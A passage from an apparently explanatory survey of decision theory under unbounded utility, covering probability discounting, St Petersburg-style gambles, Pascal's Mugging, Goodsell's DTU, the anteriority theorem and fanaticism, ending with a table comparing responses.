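| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | 0.5/0.99 × 10 ≈ 5.05 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5 |

B differs from A only in paying $90 more on number 50. But this gives number 50 an unlikely prize instead of a likely one, so the person ignores it and prefers A.

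### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

Another version, *State Discounting*, ignores unlikely states of the world. In the last example, the person ignores numbers 50 and 51 for both prospects. A and B then tie, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B.

States raise the same problem as outcomes, because we can divide them as finely as we like. Kosonen considers grouping states together when each available prospect yields the same amount in all of them. But the groups then depend on which prospects someone is comparing. The next example uses the same machine and a threshold of 0.02.

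| Prospect | Number 1 | Number 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form one group with a probability of 0.02, which counts. A is worth 20 and B is worth 10, so A is better.
- Between B and C, number 1 is on its own and doesn't count. B pays $10 on the other numbers and C pays $1, so B is better.
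- Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are in separate groups and neither counts. C pays $1 on the other numbers and A pays nothing, so C is better.

These preferences form a cycle. Someone could avoid it by comparing all three prospects at once, in which case they would ignore numbers 1 and 2 throughout and choose B. But if C became unavailable, they would have to switch from B to A, even though they had not chosen C.

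Kosonen also considers comparing each prospect separately with a fixed baseline, such as getting nothing. The groups then no longer depend on the other options, but people again ignore different numbers for different prospects, and A beats B in the earlier example.

### Cutting off the tails

Two more versions avoid these violations by looking at how likely a person is to do at least, or at most, a certain amount.

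*Stochastic Discounting* reduces very unlikely gains to the highest level that the player has a non-negligible chance of reaching, and treats losses in the same way. Suppose chances below 1/1,000 are negligible. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least 1,024 is 1/512, but the chance of winning at least 2,048 is 1/1,024, which is below the threshold. The player therefore counts every prize above 1,024 as 1,024, and the game is worth 11. Capping the prizes at 1,024 no longer changes the game's value.

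*Tail Discounting* orders the outcomes from worst to best and removes a probability equal to the threshold from each end. Removing the worst and best thousandth of the St Petersburg game leaves it worth about 9.99. This version doesn't need a zero point that separates gains from losses. In Kosonen's example with the $10 and $100 prizes, A and B tie at about 5.1 under both versions, and the tiebreaker selects B.

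The tiebreaker can fail, however, when games have infinite expected utility. Suppose we raise every St Petersburg prize from the twentieth toss on by one unit. The improved game and the original have the same value after discounting, and both have infinite expected utility, so they still tie. A defender could break such ties by comparing truncated expectations, which rank the improved game higher. So even a view that gives these games finite values still needs a theory of infinite prospects.

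Stochastic Discounting also needs a baseline for measuring gains. Suppose someone with $2,000 can either gain $1 for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. Utility equals money, and they ignore probabilities below 2%. If they measure changes from their current wealth, they ignore the possible loss and value the gamble at 9.9, so they accept it. If they measure final wealth, the gamble leaves them with at least $1,000 for certain and a 99% chance of another $1,010. They then value it at 1,999.9 and the sure gain at 2,001, so they refuse the gamble.

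Kosonen thinks the version based on changes better fits the idea of ignoring improbable disasters and windfalls. But because that version leaves out uncertainty about a person's starting position, it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance with respect to their final position.

### Why mixing gambles causes trouble

Tail Discounting is a form of risk weighting, apart from its tiebreaker. If the threshold is t, the risk function is 0 for probabilities up to t, 1 for probabilities of 1 − t or more, and a straight line in between. Improvements with probability t or less therefore get no weight, and those with probability 1 − t or more are treated as certain. With this function, Buchak's formula gives the same values as cutting off the two tails.

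Tail Discounting therefore breaks the sure-thing principle for much the same reason as the Allais preferences do, because how much an outcome matters depends on what else the gamble might yield. Goodsell's truncated expectations also reduce extreme prizes, but they use the same limits for every prospect, so they respect independence. The methods that Kosonen considers set a separate limit for each prospect based on its probabilities, and mixing the prospect with another can change that limit.

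Kosonen gives an example in which the consequences are severe. Getting nothing is clearly better than a coin toss between gaining $1 and losing $1 million. The example then mixes both options with a 98% chance of gaining $1.

| Mixture | Chance 1% | Chance 1% | Chance 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| With the coin toss | −$1 million | $1 | $1 |

By independence, the mixture with nothing should still be better. Under Stochastic Discounting with a threshold of 2%, however, the player ignores the loss, so the first mixture is worth 0.98 and the second 0.99. Tail Discounting with a threshold of 1% also favours the second mixture, and the result is the same however large the loss.

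Someone with these preferences would pay to prevent themselves from later replacing the coin toss in the second mixture with nothing. Kosonen (2024) traces such losses to violations of both independence and the Archimedean principle in *Probability discounting and money pumps*. The person could avoid paying by resolving in advance never to make the replacement. But if the 2% event then occurred, they would have to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when they could walk away without a loss. This seems much worse than the Allais preferences, which merely favour certainty over a slightly risky chance of more money.

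### Small risks that add up

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objects to Smith's view with an argument about series of choices. To illustrate the general problem, suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1/1,000. They will treat a 1/2,000 chance of death as zero and accept it in return for a sweet. If they do this 10,000 times, their chance of dying is over 99%.

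Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The person would then consider the whole series and see that the risk is large. This seems right for the sweets, but it lets one choice depend on how many similar choices are still to come. Kosonen adds that the reply doesn't help with the coin toss and its mixtures, because the trouble there doesn't come from repeating similar choices.

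Small chances can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines many asteroid defence systems, each with a tiny chance of preventing a collision that would otherwise almost certainly happen. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But firing has a small downside, so if each operator ignores their own chance of success, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group. Whether an operator should fire would then depend on whether other people, perhaps far away and beyond the operator's influence, face the same choice.

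### Fine's finite values

Smith allows that the threshold might not apply to simple prospects, those with finitely many outcomes, which would let people keep ordinary expected utility theory for them. But this creates another conflict with dominance. A St Petersburg game that stops after twenty tosses, and pays nothing if none of them wins, is simple, so it would be worth 20. The full game would be worth only 9.02 with a threshold of 1/1000, even though it always pays at least as much.

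The same conflict arises for any other finite value, since the shortened game is worth more than that value if it is long enough. So anyone who ranks simple prospects by expected utility can give the St Petersburg prospect a finite value only by violating statewise dominance.

Without dominance, we can assign any finite values to games like St Petersburg, as Terrence Fine's theorem in *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles* (2008) implies. This is because independence only relates the values of different mixtures. Suppose we value a St Petersburg ticket at 10. Since the ticket is a coin toss between 2 and a ticket with doubled prizes, the doubled ticket must be worth 18. We could also start with 5, which would make the doubled ticket worth 8. No finite amount of mixing connects these games to simple gambles in a way that would fix the starting value.

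Unlike Buchak and the defenders of discounting, Fine therefore doesn't need to give up independence. He instead has to question whether a prospect that is guaranteed to turn out better than another, as Altadena is compared with Pasadena, must be better. This principle is weaker than statewise dominance, which also covers cases where a prospect only might turn out better. Kosonen quotes Russell's reaction to such doubts: "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right."

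Fine's theorem shows that the axioms he uses barely constrain how to value these games. The theorem gives no reason to think that valuing Pasadena above Altadena is sensible.

### Reasons to ignore long shots with finite prizes

Unlike Fine's valuations, discounting can be motivated by cases that don't involve infinitely many prizes. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the prize is so large that paying has positive expected utility. Paying seems absurd, yet its expected utility is still positive if utility has a high enough limit. Pascal can refuse if he ignores the tiny chance that the stranger is honest.

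Under Tail Discounting, Pascal would still have to pay the stranger if he thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven. Prizes as good as the one the stranger offers are then no longer in the tail of what might happen to him, so he can't ignore them. He could avoid paying by considering only how the stranger's offer changes his prospects, but that brings back the conflict with stochastic dominance.

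Kosonen also uses discounting in population ethics. The *repugnant conclusion* is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Jacob Nebel argues for it from the premise that a mediocre life for certain is better for a person than a small enough chance of an excellent one. His argument also assumes that if one prospect is better than another for each person, it is better overall.

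Kosonen holds that that assumption fails if people ignore small probabilities. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has only a negligible chance of being hit. If they ignore that chance, firing is better in prospect for everyone, although the bullet will very probably injure somebody. So an argument about what is good for each person need not apply to the whole population. Opponents of the repugnant conclusion may welcome this, but they must then accept that something can be better in prospect for every individual and still be clearly wrong.

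The case for using discounting to avoid long shots is also weaker if utility is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas observe that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles. With Monton's threshold, a stranger whose promise has a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of being true can still offer a prize large enough to outweigh any sure good, but if the chance is very slightly lower, no prize would persuade anyone to pay.

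## How the arguments for the two approaches compare

Goodsell's case against the radical theories is largely about method. The classical principles have strong support, and little of it seems to depend on utility being bounded, so Goodsell thinks we should keep as many of the principles as we can. DTU shows that unbounded utility doesn't force us to give up totality, dominance or stochastic equivalence, which suggests to Goodsell that the radical theories are unnecessary.

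### What the consistency of DTU shows

This argument works well against people who would revise the classical theory only because of the paradox. They may doubt that a prospect guaranteed to turn out better must be better, but only because the St Petersburg game seems to leave no alternative. DTU is an alternative, so it removes that reason for doubt.

Most radical theories are motivated by other concerns, however. Buchak's risk weighting is motivated by the Allais choices, which involve ordinary sums of money. People who ignore tiny probabilities want to refuse Pascal's mugger, but under DTU Pascal should pay if the promised prize is good enough. For them, DTU is not a less radical way to get what they want. Russell and Isaacs similarly acknowledge that their own argument is not aimed at people who already reject the finite sure-thing principle.

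Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject stochastic equivalence because it conflicts with coherent indifference, their principle about gaining one prospect and giving up another. DTU is consistent, so we can give up coherent indifference instead. But Goodsell also proves that addition invariance, the stronger form of coherent indifference, is consistent with totality and statewise dominance. Because both sides have a consistent theory, Goodsell needs separate arguments for stochastic equivalence, such as the one about choices and news.

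So consistency is a minimum requirement. Goodsell expects any theory of unbounded utility to have some strange consequences, but a proof of consistency at least rules out a contradiction.

### Whether the orthodox theory is radical too

According to Russell and Isaacs, the best reasons for the finite sure-thing principle support the countable one almost as well. Russell writes that keeping the finite principle without its infinite counterparts "seems unprincipled". If that is right, what DTU gives up is about as basic as what the radical theories give up. DTU also drops P7, the axiom Savage used for infinite prospects, so it gives up part of Savage's own theory as well as a later addition to it.

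The usual reply is that principles about finitely many things often fail for infinitely many. A finite list of numbers has the same total in any order, but the Pasadena series does not. Russell cites an example from ethics, which Amanda Askell proved in 2018. Consider two principles about outcomes:

- If one outcome is better for everyone than another, it is better overall.
- Rearranging people's welfare in the same way in two outcomes does not change which is better.

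Adding up welfare satisfies both principles when populations are finite, but no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy both when populations are infinite. Askell's result doesn't involve risk or unbounded utility, so people who want to bound utility also need to restrict some principles that hold in finite cases.

This reply doesn't explain why DTU restricts the sure-thing principle but applies totality, stochastic equivalence and dominance to infinite prospects. Part of the reason is that dropping the countable principle removes the contradiction, while restricting totality and stochastic equivalence to simple prospects would not. Someone who already accepts unbounded utility and St Petersburg gambles therefore has to give up the countable principle. To someone who doesn't, the restriction may look like a convenient way to protect a questionable claim about value.

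The restriction would be easier to defend if some reason for the finite principle did not extend to the countable one. One such reason, suggested by Goodsell's account of the classical theory, is that different possible outcomes contribute independently to a prospect's value. So if two prospects agree on one event, we can set that event aside and compare them on the rest. This reasoning doesn't involve learning or strategies, and it leaves open how infinitely many contributions combine. Goodsell applies it consistently, using it to question full expected utility theory as well.

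A defender of DTU who relies on this reason still has to explain Lin's losses. If it is irrational to refuse free information when there are two possible answers, it is hard to see why refusing it would be rational when there are infinitely many. The defender could say that refusing information is a drawback in both cases but is not why it is a mistake to violate the finite principle. This position is coherent, but it gives up one of the most persuasive arguments for the finite principle.

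### Axioms and rules

Goodsell also thinks that supporters of rules such as Easwaran's weak expectations have generally not argued decisively for them, because they proposed ways to add up numbers before settling which basic principles to keep. Axioms make it clearer what a critic has to deny. For example, anyone who denies that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2 must reject an axiom of DTU, a symmetry principle or L1 continuity.

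Still, people also judge axioms partly by their verdicts, and a rule can support general principles. Meacham says a point in favour of difference minimizing theory is that it vindicates stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance. Daniel Bernoulli used expected utility as a rule for calculating two centuries before von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from axioms.

The demand for fundamental axioms does not favour orthodox theories over radical ones. Addition invariance is as simple as any axiom of DTU, and it explains the sure-thing principle and most of the symmetry principles. Goodsell also calls the theory that keeps the countable principle and gives up unbounded utility "elegant, powerful, and overall desirable". If simplicity and explanatory power were all that mattered, DTU would have trouble competing with either. The case for DTU depends more on how plausible its axioms are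 and on the reasons for thinking utility is unbounded.

### Intuitions about infinite cases

Meacham's view that stochastic equivalence is a "Moorean fact" is most convincing when coins alone determine the prizes. Russell agrees that it would be untenable to care morally about which fair coins someone tosses.

But Russell describes a possible exception to stochastic equivalence. Suppose an ideally sharp dart has probability zero of hitting a particular point on a board. One prospect spares a child from malaria if the dart hits that point, and another does nothing wherever the dart lands. Both give the same probabilities to the same utilities, yet the first may be better. If so, the principle as usually stated is false. Russell suspects that any plausible replacement would still make the coin gambles equally good, so our judgement about those gambles may be more secure than the general principle.

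Russell gives a different kind of argument for statewise dominance, which is that we rank prospects to find better outcomes, and if one prospect is certain to turn out better, we already know which to choose. This gives us a reason to expect dominance to hold in infinite cases, besides the fact that it seems obvious.

There is a similar argument for the countable principle. Russell quotes John Broome's view that we should not rely on less informed probabilities when more informed ones are available. A defender of DTU can answer that the more informed probabilities are not available before the coins land, even if we know what we should choose once we have them. Dominance is safer because it compares how two prospects turn out in each state, not how good they would look after we learned something.

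Goodsell suggests that, once the countable principle fails, we should trust our intuitions about unbounded utility a little less. Some comparisons that seem obvious but don't follow from DTU may require new axioms, while others may be mistaken. This caution must also apply to intuitions that favour DTU.

A related dispute concerns tiny probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats some long shots for enormous prizes as apparent counterexamples to expected value theory. Some defenders of fanaticism reply that people are prone to biases about small probabilities. Barrett accepts this but still argues for a theory that rejects fanaticism. Evidence of bias is a reason to trust an intuition less, but it doesn't show that the opposite view is true.

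### The anteriority theorem

Some of the principles used to argue for unbounded utility also fail in infinite cases. John Harsanyi's influential 1955 argument for utilitarianism relies on the *ex ante Pareto principle*, on which one prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for each person. Under *Anteriority*, a weaker principle, two prospects are equally good if each possible person is equally likely to exist under either one and, if they exist, equally likely to have a life at least as good as any given level.

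Goodsell proves that anteriority conflicts with very modest assumptions if there are infinitely many possible people. Suppose there is an endless list of possible inhabitants of Jupiter and another of possible inhabitants of Saturn, all of whom would be equally happy. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then tosses a second coin once. Four prospects add people to the existing population.

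| Prospect | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter only | 2ⁿ Jovians | 2ⁿ Jovians |
| One planet | 2ⁿ Jovians | 2ⁿ Saturnians |
| Both or neither | Nobody | 2ⁿ Jovians and 2ⁿ Saturnians |
| Double or nothing | Nobody | 2ⁿ⁺¹ Jovians |

The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Jupiter only and One planet are equally good, because they differ only in replacing some people with others who are equally happy.
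2. One planet and Both or neither are equally good by anteriority. The third Jovian, for example, exists only if n is at least 2 and the second coin lands the right way, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in both prospects. The Saturnians' chances don't change either.
3. Both or neither and Double or nothing are equally good, because they also differ only in replacing people with others who are equally happy.
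4. By transitivity, Jupiter only and Double or nothing are equally good. Both give a 1/4 chance of four extra people, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. But in the remaining half of cases, Jupiter only adds two happy people and Double or nothing adds nobody. If two extra happy people make things better, Jupiter only is better by dominance.

Someone who doubts that adding happy people makes things better can run the argument with terrible lives instead, since adding two of those surely makes things worse. The other steps seem very hard to deny, so Goodsell rejects anteriority.

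No outcome in this argument contains infinitely many people, and the argument does not assume that utility is unbounded. The failure of anteriority is therefore not a special disadvantage of DTU. People who think the value of extra lives levels off must reject anteriority even in some finite cases. If the value of a million extra lives is already close to the limit, a coin toss that creates either a million Jovians or a million Saturnians is much better than one that creates either both groups or nobody, even though each person has the same chance of existing in both cases.

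Goodsell uses the theorem to question Derek Parfit's argument against one version of the view that average welfare matters. On that version, whether we should have children can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit objected that Egyptology can't be relevant to that decision. Goodsell imagines that God will press a red or a blue button at random, and that someone on Saturn will make the blue one create 2ⁿ Saturnians. You must decide which button will create 2ⁿ Jovians. Choosing red gives One planet, and choosing blue gives Both or neither. Red is better, so what happens on Saturn is relevant to your choice, although neither planet affects the other.

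This doesn't completely defeat Parfit's objection. Saturn matters here because the same random event determines what happens on both planets, but ancient Egypt can matter to the average view even if we know exactly how everyone there lived. Russell discusses *background independence*, the principle that adding a known distant population to two prospects never changes their ranking. This principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Parfit's objection could rely on it instead.

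### Restricted principles and the case for unbounded utility

A natural response to the theorem is to restrict anteriority to prospects in which only finitely many people might exist. Goodsell shows that the restricted principle is consistent with DTU's other principles if there is a limit to how good or bad each person's life can be. Without such a limit, the restricted principle conflicts with total utilitarianism even when the population is fixed.

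The earlier tickets W, X₁ and X₂ show why. Suppose Ann and Bob are certain to exist. One prospect gives each of them the welfare that W pays, and the other gives Ann what X₁ pays and Bob what X₂ pays. Each person has the same chance of each level of welfare under both prospects, but the total is always 2 higher under the second, so total utilitarians must prefer it. Total utilitarians who think a single life can contain any amount of welfare must therefore reject even restricted anteriority. Those who base unbounded utility on the number of lives can avoid this conflict.

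Russell finds the same pattern with *separability*, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes their ranking. If only the total number of happy lives matters, separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, for much the same reason as addition invariance does. Suppose the same three tickets pay in lives, but every prize of X₁ and X₂ is reduced by one life. Each reduced ticket is worse than W by stochastic dominance. If one reduced ticket is played here and the other in a distant galaxy, separability implies that the pair is worse than two copies of W. But the pair always pays the same number of lives as two copies of W.

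Separability for simple prospects avoids this contradiction, and one of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments for fanaticism needs only this form of separability. Suppose a chance p of creating N lives here is better than a smaller chance q of creating n lives, where N is much larger than n. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain n lives exactly when the first option would succeed. The first option now gives a chance p of N + n lives in total, and the second gives a chance p + q of n lives. By separability, the first is still better, so a slightly lower chance of many more lives is an improvement. A series of such trades, like the devil's, leads to fanaticism.

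Russell asks why we should accept separability only for simple prospects. The obvious reason, that distant galaxies are irrelevant if we can't affect them, also supports the unrestricted principle. The unrestricted principle, together with stochastic dominance and some modest assumptions, implies that fanaticism is false. One theory that satisfies the unrestricted principle limits each galaxy's value separately and adds the values together. But in this theory, a nearly perfect galaxy can't be improved enough to make up for large losses elsewhere.

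Principles about learning create the same difficulty. The unrestricted reflection principles rule out fanaticism, but the finite sure-thing principle helps to support it when we add background independence. Russell illustrates this with a theory in which n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ:

- One life for certain has utility −1/2, and a coin toss between none and two has expected utility −5/8. The certain life is better.
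- By background independence, a known distant population of miserable people must not reverse this ranking. The formula must therefore also apply when misery outweighs happiness.
- If misery outweighs happiness by ten lives, utility is −2¹⁰ = −1,024, and there is no lower limit.

This theory avoids fanaticism about good outcomes but implies fanaticism about bad ones. Russell proves that, given stochastic equivalence and a few further assumptions, every theory that satisfies both principles implies at least one of these two kinds of fanaticism.

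Part of the appeal of total utilitarianism combined with expected utility was that it followed from simple, general principles, but it now satisfies only restricted versions of some of them. Russell suspects that the need for restrictions shows something wrong with the underlying ideas, but does not conclude that fanaticism is false. Goodsell quotes an earlier draft in which Russell wrote that arguments from restricted principles do not have "nearly the same immediate grip".

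Goodsell accepts much of this criticism and concedes that the theorem counts somewhat against unbounded utility, since some of the most natural arguments for it no longer work. But Goodsell designed the chocolate argument to avoid relying on anteriority. It needs only expected utility for simple prospects and the judgement that 99n lives matter more than a chocolate bar. Because that judgement is about a particular case, it keeps its support when a general principle fails. Goodsell's argument about rescuing groups of ten seems more vulnerable, because it moves from what is best for each group alone to what is best for all of them.

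A total utilitarian who accepts DTU can also explain why separability holds only in part. They rank simple prospects by expected total welfare, and a distant population adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. When the expectations are infinite or undefined, there may be no definite amount to cancel. But this explanation assumes that value is proportional to total welfare, which already makes utility unbounded, so it can't also be an argument for unbounded utility. Russell's criticism therefore weakens the arguments from general principles more than the theory itself.

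### Losses, gains and replies

| Response | Main loss | Main gain | Best reply to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit utility | Enough lives saved can make further lives matter less than a chocolate bar | Keeps every classical principle, including the countable one | Our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable |
| Exclude gambles with unbounded prizes | Decision theory depends on doubtful claims about physics or knowledge | Every available gamble can have an expected utility | Nobody can really offer such gambles |
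| Drop the countable sure-thing principle, as DTU does | Sure losses and payments to avoid information | Keeps totality, dominance, stochastic equivalence and the finite sure-thing principle | Finite principles often fail in infinite cases |
| Reject stochastic equivalence and keep addition invariance | Gambles with the same chances of the same prizes can differ in value | One axiom explains the sure-thing principle and most of the symmetries | Stochastic equivalence still holds for simple prospects |
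| Leave some infinite prospects unranked | No verdict on some choices, and the countable principle still fails | Avoids arbitrary rankings that nobody can write down | People can settle particular comparisons when they need to |
| Require only that people avoid stochastically dominated options | Permits many choices that seem clearly wrong | Keeps the countable principle without limiting the value of outcomes | Uncertainty about the rest of the world rules out many of those choices |
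| Weight outcomes by risk | Violates the sure-thing principle in ordinary choices, and large enough prizes still have no finite value | Allows the common preferences in the Allais choices | Extra caution about bad outcomes seems reasonable |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | Can favour a small gain over avoiding a real risk of disaster | Refuses many long shots and gives the St Petersburg game a finite value | People can evaluate related choices together |
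| Reject statewise dominance | A prospect certain to turn out better may not be better | Allows finite values for all the problem games | Dominance can still hold for simple prospects |
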